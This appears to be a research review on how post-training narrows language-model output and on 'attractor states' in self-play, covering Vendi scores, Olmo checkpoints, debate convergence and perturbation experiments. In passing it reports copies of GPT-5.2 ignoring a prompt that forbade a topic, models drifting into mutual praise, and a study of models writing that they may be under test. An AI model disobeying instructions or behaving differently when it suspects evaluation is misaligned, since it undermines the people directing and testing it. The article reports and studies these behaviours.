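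To calculate a Vendi score, one puts the similarity between every pair of answers into a table of 16 rows and 16 columns and divides each number by 16. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table add up to 1, and they show how the answers divide into separate directions of meaning. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If all 16 answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If the answers have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/16 and the score is 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers give a score of 2. But fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer give a score of only 1.26, because the score depends on how common each answer is.

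The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the fully trained ones. The next table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a share of the base model's distance:

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

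DPO removed almost six times as much variety from the Instruct models as from the Think models, and both ended with about the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little variety left to lose. Earlier training on answers from only two teachers had made their outputs very similar, so the preferred and rejected answers were probably similar too.

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety left after SFT in Think, more than a third in Instruct, and about half in Tulu 3. Preference training can therefore have a large effect even though SFT accounts for more of the total loss. None of the 13 checkpoints had DPO without SFT first, so the study can't show what preference training alone would do to the base model.

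Think and Instruct are also not fully independent. Instruct's loss was 62% before the second round of SFT restored some variety and reduced it to 38%. This suggests that SFT with broader data can reverse part of an earlier collapse. But the Instruct data also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the recovery.

The effects also varied a lot between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the variety of the Instruct model's answers. RLVR, which isn't preference training, then removed 37% of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but got only 50 to 61% of the problems right, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Some of the difference in variety may therefore just reflect how little they had learned.

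In story writing, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording, however, became more varied. For the Think model, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The farewells between copies of Olmo 3.1 Instruct also used fresh wording while their meaning stayed almost constant.

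To test whether written reasoning itself narrows the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without it. They conclude that variety didn't recover and that the loss is in the model's weights, but their results vary by task. For summaries of news articles, the average distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279, although the quality of the summaries fell sharply. There was little change on most other tasks.

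This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who recovered variety by asking for several answers with probabilities. Their method changes what the model is asked to do, which removing the reasoning does not.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Losing variety is sometimes an improvement. If a model used to give eight different wrong answers to a sum and now always gives the right one, its answers are more alike because it makes fewer mistakes.

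Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks whose answers a program could check, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. If, for example, the average distance between answers fell from 0.30 to 0.10 overall and from 0.20 to 0.10 among the correct ones, the total loss would be 0.20 and the loss among correct answers would be 0.10. Half of the total loss would then be a real narrowing, and the other half would come from having fewer errors.

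By this measure, about 83% of the loss of variety in a test of how well models follow precise instructions was real narrowing. The figure was 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The trained models got about 15 right, with scores of roughly 1.3 to 1.6.

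Sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one is a common way to improve accuracy, but this similarity makes it less effective. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less to gain because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also so alike that they hardly counted as separate attempts. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, because the models tended to repeat the same misconception across their answers.

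Conversations with no task can't be divided in this way, because a farewell or a discussion of consciousness is neither correct nor incorrect. The closest results are for stories and questions about values. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Here too, the embeddings show that the answers became more similar, but not which opinions disappeared.

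### Some models are too varied

A base model is only one possible standard of comparison. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

They then divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it was meant to represent. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, two people chosen at random give the same answer 52% of the time. If the model's answers split 98.8% to 1.2%, two of them match 97.6% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.9.

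Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with two to four billion parameters, on questions from three large social surveys. Three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means less variety than humans. On programming problems, they compared the structure of the solutions and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers.

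Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the collision probabilities of the model and the human answers can't differ by more than

$$\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's. SFT tries to reduce exactly this divergence, so with enough data and a capable enough model, the variety has to approach the human level. With too little data, the error can go in either direction. They confirmed this by training thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities.

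These results help explain why Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 lose variety at SFT. SFT moves a model towards the level of variety in its examples, so a model that learns to imitate two teachers with fairly uniform answers will give fairly uniform answers itself.

Skobelev and colleagues note that more preference data doesn't remove the mechanisms that concentrate the optimum of preference training. If raters favour typical text, more ratings only estimate that preference more accurately. SFT on varied human answers could still correct the result afterwards. It did so for these models, but they were small and the tests covered only surveys and code.

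### Default collapse and lost steerability

A model with a narrow default can still do something else if a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether this flexibility survives further training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two options reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one side and regularly checked which option the models chose by default and whether they could still choose the other when instructed.

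With SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after only a small part of the first pass through the data, even on questions about work and family, which the training data left out. The shift also appeared in answers the models wrote in their own words, although they were trained only on multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse.

With more training, the models also became harder to steer, increasingly choosing the trained side even when the prompt contained a description of the other side and an instruction to follow it. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

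Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing the instruction or no longer understood it. They showed the models a description of one side and asked which option matched it. In most cases where steering failed, the models got this wrong too. Training them only on these recognition questions restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, so the results don't show how steerable commercial models are. They do suggest that training could make end states harder to leave by making a model less responsive to instructions and changes of subject. Copies of GPT-5.2 went back to designing systems despite a prompt that forbade it, and lost steerability is one possible reason, though nobody has tested this. Even if it is the reason, preference training isn't necessarily the cause, since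 SFT alone reduced steerability in Dierking's experiments.

### Similarity across models

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied open-ended requests and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found that the outputs of aligned models are highly similar across a wide range of model families and sizes.

Typicality bias would have this effect if the models started from similar base models. Suppose two companies' base models give the same answer with probabilities of 60% and 55%, and otherwise both give the same second answer. The two models agree 51% of the time. If preference training raises both distributions to the fifth power and renormalizes them, the probabilities rise to 88% and 73%, and the models agree 68% of the time. Agreement rises because both companies amplified a preference that was already in their data, without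 either copying the other.

Shared training examples are another possible cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. When developers train new models on the outputs of existing ones, as with Olmo 3, such habits can spread from one company's models to another's.

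Models that give similar single answers don't always seem to behave alike in self-play. When Grok, GPT-5.2 and Claude talked freely with copies of themselves, each model's conversations ended in a different way. Small differences between models may grow over many turns, even if their first replies are similar.

### From single answers to conversations

Most of these studies sample many separate answers to each prompt, so no answer affects a later one as it would in a conversation. The variety they measure doesn't determine whether a conversation will settle into an attractor state.

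A model that always replies with the next whole number would have no variety in its answers, since the same message always gets the same reply, but two copies could count forever without repeating themselves. A model that picks at random from a hundred goodbyes would do well on a test of variety in wording, but two copies talking to each other would never get past saying goodbye.

Diversity loss could still contribute to attractors, because a less varied model produces fewer of the unlikely outputs that can break a loop. But diversity loss could also make conversations follow the same path to an end state that a more varied model would reach by many routes. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to run whole conversations from the same openings at each stage of training, which the public Olmo checkpoints make possible.

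## How can researchers measure an attractor?

Running whole conversations at each stage of training would produce thousands of replies, and researchers would need a rule for deciding which conversations had ended in the same place. They could reuse methods from two 2026 studies. Ko and Geiping measured where debates between models end, while Kaplanski interrupted a model that was continuing its own text and measured whether it recovered. Neither study compared chat models with their base models, so their results can't show what preference training does.

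### Where debates end

Ko and Geiping told each copy it was taking part in an online discussion forum and assigned it a viewpoint. The topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. For example, they assigned one copy the view that free college tuition would reduce student debt and the other the view that it would cost taxpayers billions.

To compare debates on different topics, they centred the embedding $e_i$ of each reply by subtracting the average over the set $I_k$ of all replies on the same topic:

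$$x_i = e_i - \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{j \in I_k} e_j$$

A model's endpoint on a topic is the result for its last reply. The spread $W(A)$ of model A's endpoints is their average squared distance from their own centre. The separation score compares this spread with the distance to the nearest other model:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from the nearest other model's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

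However, the score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set plus the average squared distance $D$ from the second set to the first set's centre. So

$$S(A) = \frac{W(A) + D}{W(A)} = 1 + \frac{D}{W(A)}$$

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2 against each other, so 2 is a more sensible threshold than 1. Four of the eight models scored below 2. For all four, the nearest other model was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were close together and fairly central. Its endpoints were closer to the centre of Nemotron's region than Nemotron's own endpoints typically were. The score therefore doesn't show that the two models can be told apart, although they could still be easy to distinguish, as a tight group of points is from a wide ring around it.

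A silhouette score is more informative because it compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1. When Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model, the score was 0.066, and when they grouped them by topic it was −0.032. Randomly shuffled labels almost never gave values like these. The model therefore matters more than the topic, but the groups are only weakly separated. (They calculated this after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, which loses a lot of information.)

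The regions are also wide. In five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were further apart at the last turn than at the first. Six of the models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, presumably because that turn is the shared opening message, so this doesn't cleanly compare early replies with late ones. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that each model converges to a single point.

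### How far one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be where models A and B end on a topic in self-play, and let $m_A$ be where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is the share of the distance to $s_B$ that A covers:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

Suppose the self-play endpoints are 10 units apart, and in the mixed debate A ends 3 units along the line towards B and 4 units to the side of it. The pull on A is 0.3, and its sideways movement is 0.4.

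Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665. But GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, while Haiku debated five other models, so the ranking partly depends on which models debated each other. Against GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini moved only about 0.30 of the way towards its opponent's position.

The pull also has a baseline above zero, because chance can produce an apparent pull even when a model ignores its partner completely. The model's endpoint varies from run to run, so if its self-play run happened to end unusually far from the partner, its next run will probably end closer. In the extreme case, where both models' endpoints come from the same distribution, chance alone gives a value of about 0.5. Ko and Geiping could find the baseline by treating a second self-play run as if it were a mixed debate.

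They ran a similar check on sideways movement, which averaged 0.817. When they replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic, the average was still 0.752. Differences between topics could therefore account for most of the sideways movement.

A second measure, contraction, avoids the baseline problem, because two fresh runs should on average be as far apart as the first two. It compares the distance between the models in mixed play with their distance in self-play:

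$$C = 1 - \frac{\|m_A - m_B\|}{\|s_A - s_B\|}$$

Contraction averaged 23.6% across 17 model pairs, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. With a different embedding model, the average is about 26.5%, and the same pairs have the lowest and highest values.

The order of the calculation affected the results more than the embedding did. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring distances, contraction rose to 44.0%, and in 7 of the 17 pairs a different model appeared to have the stronger influence. Averaging first cancels out differences between topics, so the models appear to agree more than they do in any actual debate.

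### An attractor or a recognisable style?

A model's replies could occupy their own region of embedding space just because the model has a recognisable style. If one model often uses bold type and another opens every reply with a compliment, their embeddings may differ from each other throughout, even if neither conversation drifts toward a particular state.

The regions persisted with neutral roles and different random seeds, but they would also persist if the models simply had a fixed style. Better evidence comes from how the conversations changed. Ko and Geiping had another language model grade every turn. Between the first and last few turns, average agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. In one debate on school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini stopped arguing and praised each other's dedication instead. Claude Opus 4.5 first refined its position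 and later gave replies such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

The debates drifted, but much of the drift was common to several models. If most models become more agreeable, each in its own style, their conversations will end in separate regions even though they are all moving towards mutual agreement. In that case, mutual agreement would be the attractor, and the separate regions would reflect only the models' different styles.

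One of Kaplanski's controls could help separate a model's style from the effect of feedback. In this control, the model responds to the same opening at every step without seeing its earlier replies. If these replies already fall in the model's region, the region reflects style. If only long conversations reach it, the feedback matters. Researchers could also test whether the model returns to its self-play region after talking to a different partner. Ko and Geiping kept the same partner throughout each debate, but replacing the partner with a copy of the model halfway through would show whether the model moves back.

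### Disturbing a loop

Kaplanski tests directly for a return. In the main loop, GPT-4o-mini continued its own text by up to 120 tokens at each of 30 steps. Halfway through, the program inserted a block from late in another run, so that it read like a plausible part of a different text. To classify the endings, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of each run, reduced the embeddings to 10 dimensions and sorted them into 12 clusters.

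Each opening had two undisturbed runs, A and B, and one disturbed run, Z. If $C$ is the cluster where a run ends, then

$$\text{floor} = P(C_A \neq C_B), \qquad \text{net effect} = P(C_Z \neq C_A) - \text{floor}$$

The stochastic floor, the share of undisturbed pairs that ended in different clusters, was 34.7%. The loop could still have attractors. We would expect a floor of 35% if about 77% of runs from each opening ended in one cluster and 23% in another.

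With 20 inserted tokens, 41.5% of disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner, and with 400 tokens 67% did. The rate passed 50% at around 40 tokens, or about two sentences. Chance accounts for about 35 percentage points of each rate, so the net effect was only about 15 points at 40 tokens and 32 points at 400. Without this correction, two sentences would appear to redirect half of all runs. In a smaller test, an off-topic, encyclopedia-style paragraph changed the ending in about a quarter of runs, which is no more than chance would produce.

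The estimate of 40 tokens is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. The runs came from only five families of openings, and the families responded differently. In a small pilot, 90% of the philosophical runs with 200 inserted tokens ended elsewhere, compared with 30% of the creative ones.

### Moving and staying moved

If a run's ending changes, the disturbance may have pushed the run somewhere new, or the run may have drifted there by itself. Kaplanski therefore also checked which cluster each run was in just before and just after the insertion. After a 400-token insertion, 69 of 200 runs jumped to another cluster. By the end, 32 were still in that cluster, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 had moved on to a third.

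So only 16% of all runs jumped and stayed where they landed, far fewer than the 67% that ended differently from their partner. The 13 runs that jumped and then returned come closest to behaving as an attractor would predict. But the 131 runs that never jumped could also have been stable, or the disturbance may have been too small a part of the measured text to change its cluster.

The results depended heavily on how much text the loop kept. In these runs, the program deleted everything except the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted block disappeared within 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski then repeated the experiment with the full history:

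| Inserted text and result | Latest 12,000 characters | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, still in the new cluster | 16% | 29% |
| 400 tokens, outside the original cluster | 36% | 53% |
| 1,500 tokens, still in the new cluster | not tested | 51% |
| 1,500 tokens, outside the original cluster | not tested | 79% |

All the figures count only runs that jumped at the insertion. (The 36% doesn't match the breakdown of the 69 runs, which implies 28%.)

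With limited memory, many runs may have recovered because the program deleted the disturbance, so these recoveries are weak evidence about the model itself. With full history, the model can recover by copying the text from before the disturbance. Neither version alone shows which pattern the model would move toward if it couldn't see the old pattern or the disturbance.

### When the update rule does the work

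The problem is clearer when each output replaces the previous text. Let $X_t$ be the text the model sees at step $t$ and $Y_t$ its output. In the main loop, $X_{t+1}$ is $X_t$ followed by $Y_t$, but in a replacing loop, $X_{t+1} = Y_t$. If a researcher overwrites $Y_t$ in a replacing loop, the new text becomes the entire next input, which guarantees a change at that step regardless of the model.

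Kaplanski tested two ways of inserting text into a loop. One overwrites the model's output with the inserted text, and the other shows the model the text for one step but keeps the model's own output as the next input. In a loop that paraphrased its last output, overwriting with 200 tokens changed the ending in 98% of runs, and showing the text changed it in 18%. In the main loop, where overwriting only adds text to the history, the figures were 70% and 36%. Kaplanski concludes that loops that replace their text at each step appear fragile mostly because of that update rule.

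The 98% figure is still relevant to the second test, whether different starting points lead to the same place. In this loop, the ending depended on the starting text. If paraphrasing led every text to a common ending, even a complete replacement would eventually end there. Kaplanski had a separate model describe the clusters, and by its descriptions they mostly followed the family and topic of the opening.

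In the main loop, by contrast, the clusters followed register and style, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial. So the ending a run returns to can be a style. The useful distinction is between a style a model has from the start and one that a conversation drifts into and returns to after a disturbance.

### An effect that faded with time

When Kaplanski continued the full-history runs for another 50 steps, the evidence that the loop resisted a medium-sized disturbance better than a smaller or larger one weakened. At the original endpoint, 51% of runs were still in their new cluster after a disturbance of 1,500 tokens, 31% after 2,000 and 40% after 3,000. After the extra steps, the figures were 53%, 46% and 46%. The gap between 2,000 tokens and the average of the other two shrank from 14.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and its 95% interval now included zero.

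The way he identified the new cluster also contributed to the gap. A block of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, so the 4,000 characters he measured just after the insertion were mostly inserted text. When he waited three more steps before recording the new cluster, about half the original gap disappeared. He designed these checks after seeing the result, but they are still a good reason to distrust a pattern measured at a single turn.

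### What each instrument misses

Embedding clusters can group replies that share a meaning or style without sharing words, but the researcher has to decide how finely to divide the replies. With 12 clusters, 16% of Kaplanski's runs jumped to another cluster and stayed there. The figure was 10% with 4 clusters and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. That method found only one or two large groups in undisturbed runs of the main loop, so some moves between the 12 clusters may have occurred within a single basin.

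The amount of text matters too. When Kaplanski embedded only the last output instead of the last 4,000 characters, the 16% became 27%.

Checking for exact recurrence, as Geng and colleagues did to measure recurrence time, requires no such choices. It detects rigid loops well, such as the two-step cycles of empty assistant phrases that some Olmo checkpoints in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* had entered by turn 11. But it misses farewells that change a few words each time.

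Researchers can also measure repetition by compressing a transcript. Programs such as gzip store a repeated phrase once and then refer back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio as a quick measure that captures the same information as several older measures of vocabulary. Some papers divide the original size by the compressed size, while others do the reverse, so a 10,000-byte transcript that compresses to 2,500 bytes can have a reported ratio of 4 or 0.25.

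Transcript length is a bigger problem. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that model-written text becomes more compressible as it gets longer, while human text does not. A long transcript can therefore look more repetitive than a short one even if neither conversation has settled into an attractor. Researchers could look for settling by comparing early and late passages cut to the same length.

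Neither method would detect a sentence structure that repeats in entirely new words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) addresses this by replacing every word with its part of speech before compressing the text. "The harbour stays calm" and "The wind stays gentle" both become "article, noun, verb, adjective". This would probably detect Olmo's farewells, but it would also count two sentences on unrelated subjects as a repetition if they have the same structure.

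Word entropy measures how evenly a reply spreads its words. If a word makes up a share $p_w$ of the reply, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

Calculated from word frequencies, the token entropy of "thank you dear friend" is 2 bits and that of "thank you thank you" is 1 bit. This measure ignores word order and tends to fall when replies get shorter, so a brief but original answer can score lower than a long, formulaic one. Token entropy can also refer to the model's uncertainty about its next token, which can fall before the text starts to repeat. Measuring this uncertainty requires access to the model's probabilities.

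Different measures can give conflicting results for the same conversations. In the debates, word entropy fell steadily. Ko and Geiping also measured how many words consecutive replies shared in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but only to about 0.2 for Claude and Grok. The similarity in meaning between a model's consecutive replies stayed flat or fell, and the debates kept moving away from their original topics. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would conclude that the debates were settling, but might conclude the opposite from measuring only meaning.

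Graded traits are the easiest to interpret. The judge model gave Claude Haiku 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, well above any other model, and partners made more of these comments when paired with Haiku. But the judge scored only the traits it was given, and spirituality wasn't one of them, so a "spiritual bliss" conversation would have registered as agreement, positivity and perhaps gratitude.

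Asking a model about its own state is riskier because the question can shape the answer, as may have happened with DeepSeek in *Mapping LLM attractor states*. Ko and Geiping asked each model for its opinion on the debate topic after every turn, using two wordings, and got very similar results, so the wording is less likely to have produced the answers.

Reading the transcripts also helps. In the run where a copy of Claude claimed to be human, a reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noticed that the copy's reply began with the label that normally introduces a user's message, so the model may have just continued the transcript's format. An embedding could easily have placed this reply in its own cluster.

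### A protocol

The following experiment combines the strengths of both studies and could run on any model whose developer publishes checkpoints from each stage of training.

1. Write at least 20 openings of different kinds, including practical tasks and dull questions. When Kaplanski tried to predict a run's final cluster from step 10 in a loop between a curious user and a helpful assistant, accuracy was 60% when the training data included similar openings and 34% when it didn't. Many openings of one kind can therefore make endings look more predictable than they are.

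2. Fix the temperature, the length of replies and the context-update rule. Run several conversations from each opening with different random seeds, for at least 30 turns.

3. At the midpoint, make three copies of each conversation. Continue two of them undisturbed and disturb the third. Because all three share the same history, any difference must have arisen after the midpoint. The two undisturbed copies give the stochastic floor. Detecting a rise from 35% to 50% takes roughly 170 conversations per condition, and more if conversations from the same opening tend to end alike.

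4. Use two kinds of disturbance, an off-topic message and a passage from another conversation's ending. Test each with the earlier history intact and with it removed. If the model goes back to its old pattern even without the earlier text, copying can't explain the return.

5. Continue for at least as many turns after the disturbance as before it, and record the state at several points. In Kaplanski's dialogue loop, a disturbance at step 15 changed 78% of endings and one at step 25 changed 52%. This may mean that the dialogue had become harder to move, but the later disturbance also had only four steps left to take effect.

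6. Decide what counts as the same ending before looking at the results. Then repeat the analysis with a second embedding model, a different number of clusters and one measure that doesn't use embeddings. In Kaplanski's main loop, the rate at which runs came back close to an earlier state was 0.29 with one embedding model and 0.10 with another.

7. Repeat everything with the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained checkpoint, using the same openings and the same plain-text format for turns. Compare how often each one settles and returns, and separately where it ends up. If the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints return equally often but to different themes, preference training has changed the content of the attractor without creating the tendency to have one.

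## Does preference training create the attractors?

No published study seems to have compared whole conversations from a base model with those from preference-trained versions of the same model, which researchers would need to do to answer this question. Existing studies either follow chat models through several stages of training without including the base model, or run base models in a loop without comparing them with preference-trained versions. Together, they suggest that conversations can settle without preference training, but that what they settle into depends strongly on training.

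### Three explanations

The most direct explanation is that a model ends up in gratitude or stillness because training rewarded that kind of answer. Ko and Geiping describe a version of this idea from research on persona drift, in which a model without a human partner converges to whatever character training reinforced most. If so, a base model in the same loop should keep wandering, or at least settle much less often.

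Alternatively, models may reach these end states because they keep reading their own output, while training only determines what the states contain. Any language model would then tend to settle into one, but a base model might end up repeating a list or a line from a web page instead of a farewell.

It is also possible that long loops push a chat model back towards the behaviour of its base model, which *models have some pretty funny attractor states* calls "base model mode". An exchange in which two copies thank each other for 30 turns looks nothing like the conversations in the training data, so habits learned from those conversations may stop applying. If so, a base model should end up in much the same states as the chat model.

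| Explanation | Base model in the same loop | Chat models from the same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Training creates the end states | Rarely settles | Settle more often after more training |
| The loop creates them and training supplies the content | Settles about as often, but elsewhere | Settle in different places |
| The loop undoes the training | Settles in the same places | End up alike |

The differences between Claude, Grok and GPT-5.2 can't distinguish between these explanations, because the three models also have different base models. Their conversations would still end differently if each model reverted to its own base model. More than one explanation can be partly true. If a base model settled in 60% of conversations and its chat version in 90%, the loop would account for most of the settling and training would account for the rest.

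### Conversations between Olmo checkpoints

The February 2026 survey comes closest to testing these predictions because its researcher repeated the 30-turn experiment on checkpoints of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter Instruct and Think models, with five conversations per checkpoint.

The tightest loops came from SFT. At step 1,000 of the Think model's SFT, one copy listed the ways it could help and added a long chain of postscripts ("P.P.P.S. And remember, I'm always here!"), and the two copies then repeated the whole message to each other. By step 6,000, all five conversations were repeating in exact two-step cycles. In one, each copy kept saying it was glad they shared a commitment to respectful conversation and asking what was on the other's mind. The Instruct model also produced only empty assistant phrases after SFT.

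After DPO, the Instruct model's conversations were far more varied. They included a programming tutorial, plans for a festival about artificial general intelligence, and a fantasy story in which glowing grass spreads through a village and makes people confess their secrets. The story's plot kept advancing from turn to turn.

The Think model changed again during RLVR. At steps 50 and 500, its copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in near-silence, which the researcher calls "zen". The copies exchanged plant emoji and lines such as "(Just being. Together.)". With the released model, only two of the five conversations ended this way. A third was still making progress on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and the remaining two had little in common with the rest.

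These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that preference training builds the basins. If it did, the loops should have tightened at DPO, but they were tightest before it and loosened afterwards. The near-silent endings became common only late in RLVR, which isn't preference training. (That stage may not be entirely free of preferences, though, because Olmo's reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where a program can't simply check the answer.)

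The reader who compressed the survey's transcript files also compressed those from the Olmo checkpoints, and the results support the same conclusion. The 13 files from the 32-billion-parameter Think model's SFT checkpoints shrank by factors of 17 to 54. The file from its DPO checkpoint shrank by a factor of 16, and those from its RLVR checkpoints and the released model by 15 to 17. In the older Olmo 2, the factor fell from 20 after SFT to 17 after DPO and 15 in the final model. However, the four files from SFT step 1,000 alone ranged from 17 to 54, so a single file isn't a reliable guide to a checkpoint.

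DPO made conversations more varied, even though it made single answers from a smaller Olmo 3 model less varied. This may be because the SFT models had mostly learned to offer help, and two copies offering each other help have no task to work on. If DPO favours answers with more substance, the copies have something to build on, even if each would build on it in a similar way every time.

The checkpoints are also evidence against the idea that loops undo training. They share a base model, so if loops undid training, their conversations should have ended alike. But they ended in offers of help, in fiction or in near-silence, depending on the training stage. The researcher noted that the endings early in fine-tuning looked a lot like a base model, with large amounts of repeated text. The form may be similar, but the wording, such as "I'm always here!", is typical of an assistant. The survey included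 no base checkpoint, so even the similarity in form is only an impression.

With only five conversations per checkpoint, a gap at least as large as four against two would appear about a third of the time even if the checkpoint at step 2,300 and the released model had the same tendency towards zen. The SFT result is firmer, because exact loops in all five conversations are unlikely unless looping is common. But the researcher looked at many checkpoints and naturally described the most striking ones.

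The researcher also removed the Think model's written reasoning, so the transcripts don't show whether the copies noticed they were in a loop or reasoned at length before answering "Yes." The Instruct model doesn't have this problem, but the RLVR results come from the Think model.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used the same approach to measure a different behaviour, how often the model wrote that it might be undergoing a test, with about 200 effective samples per checkpoint. This was rare in the base model, common during SFT, much rarer after DPO and common again during RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. The up-and-down pattern resembles the one in the conversations and shows that a late stage can restore a behaviour that DPO had suppressed. A researcher who compared only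 the base and released models would have missed this and might have credited the whole change to preference training.

### A thousand rounds

Much longer conversations show how far models drift without interruption. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a task. Each copy's prompt contained a name and the statement "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." At each round, the copies received the most recent messages and older ones that the program retrieved as relevant. There were three runs for each of the five main models: DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

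Kong and colleagues computed an embedding $e_t$ for every ten rounds of text and measured its distance from the first ten:

$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1)$$

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing. In the last 200 rounds, the models introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice as many as they would have by drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies. Kong and colleagues call this combination of new words and little movement in meaning "semantic collapse".

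The distance alone doesn't show that the conversations narrowed. It is 0 at the start by definition, so a plateau means that the copies stayed fairly close to where they began, and they could still have been covering many subjects. Other measures do show some narrowing, though "collapse" is a strong word for the size of the change. A Vendi diversity score, scaled here to a maximum of 1, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. The change was clearer in a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The effective number of topics in ten rounds fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

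Different models also ended up in different states. A classifier trained on shorter runs could still tell which model had produced the text, giving the correct model an average probability between 72% and 99%, compared with 20% for guessing. In another comparison, four models all moved from making statements to asking questions, but three became warmer and GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. This fits the view that the loop causes models to settle and training affects the content, although these models differ in much more than their preference training.

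People's discussions moved further from their starting point than models' did. Kong and colleagues took 20,000 tokens of human comments on each of six AskReddit questions and had three copies of a model discuss each question at the same length. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models, and the Vendi scores were 0.56 and 0.25. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, people's messages also moved further from the first one, though differences in message length explained part of the gap.

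But a Reddit thread isn't much like three copies of a model talking to each other. New people keep arriving, and many of them answer the original question without reading the other comments. Adjusting for the number of contributors hardly changed the gap in distance, but it doesn't correct for people not reading each other's comments. Three people talking for hours would be a better comparison.

### Thirteen attempts to prevent it

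Kong and colleagues then tested 13 ways to make the conversations more varied, usually with three runs of 200 rounds per model and condition. None reliably broadened the range of meaning while keeping the text coherent.

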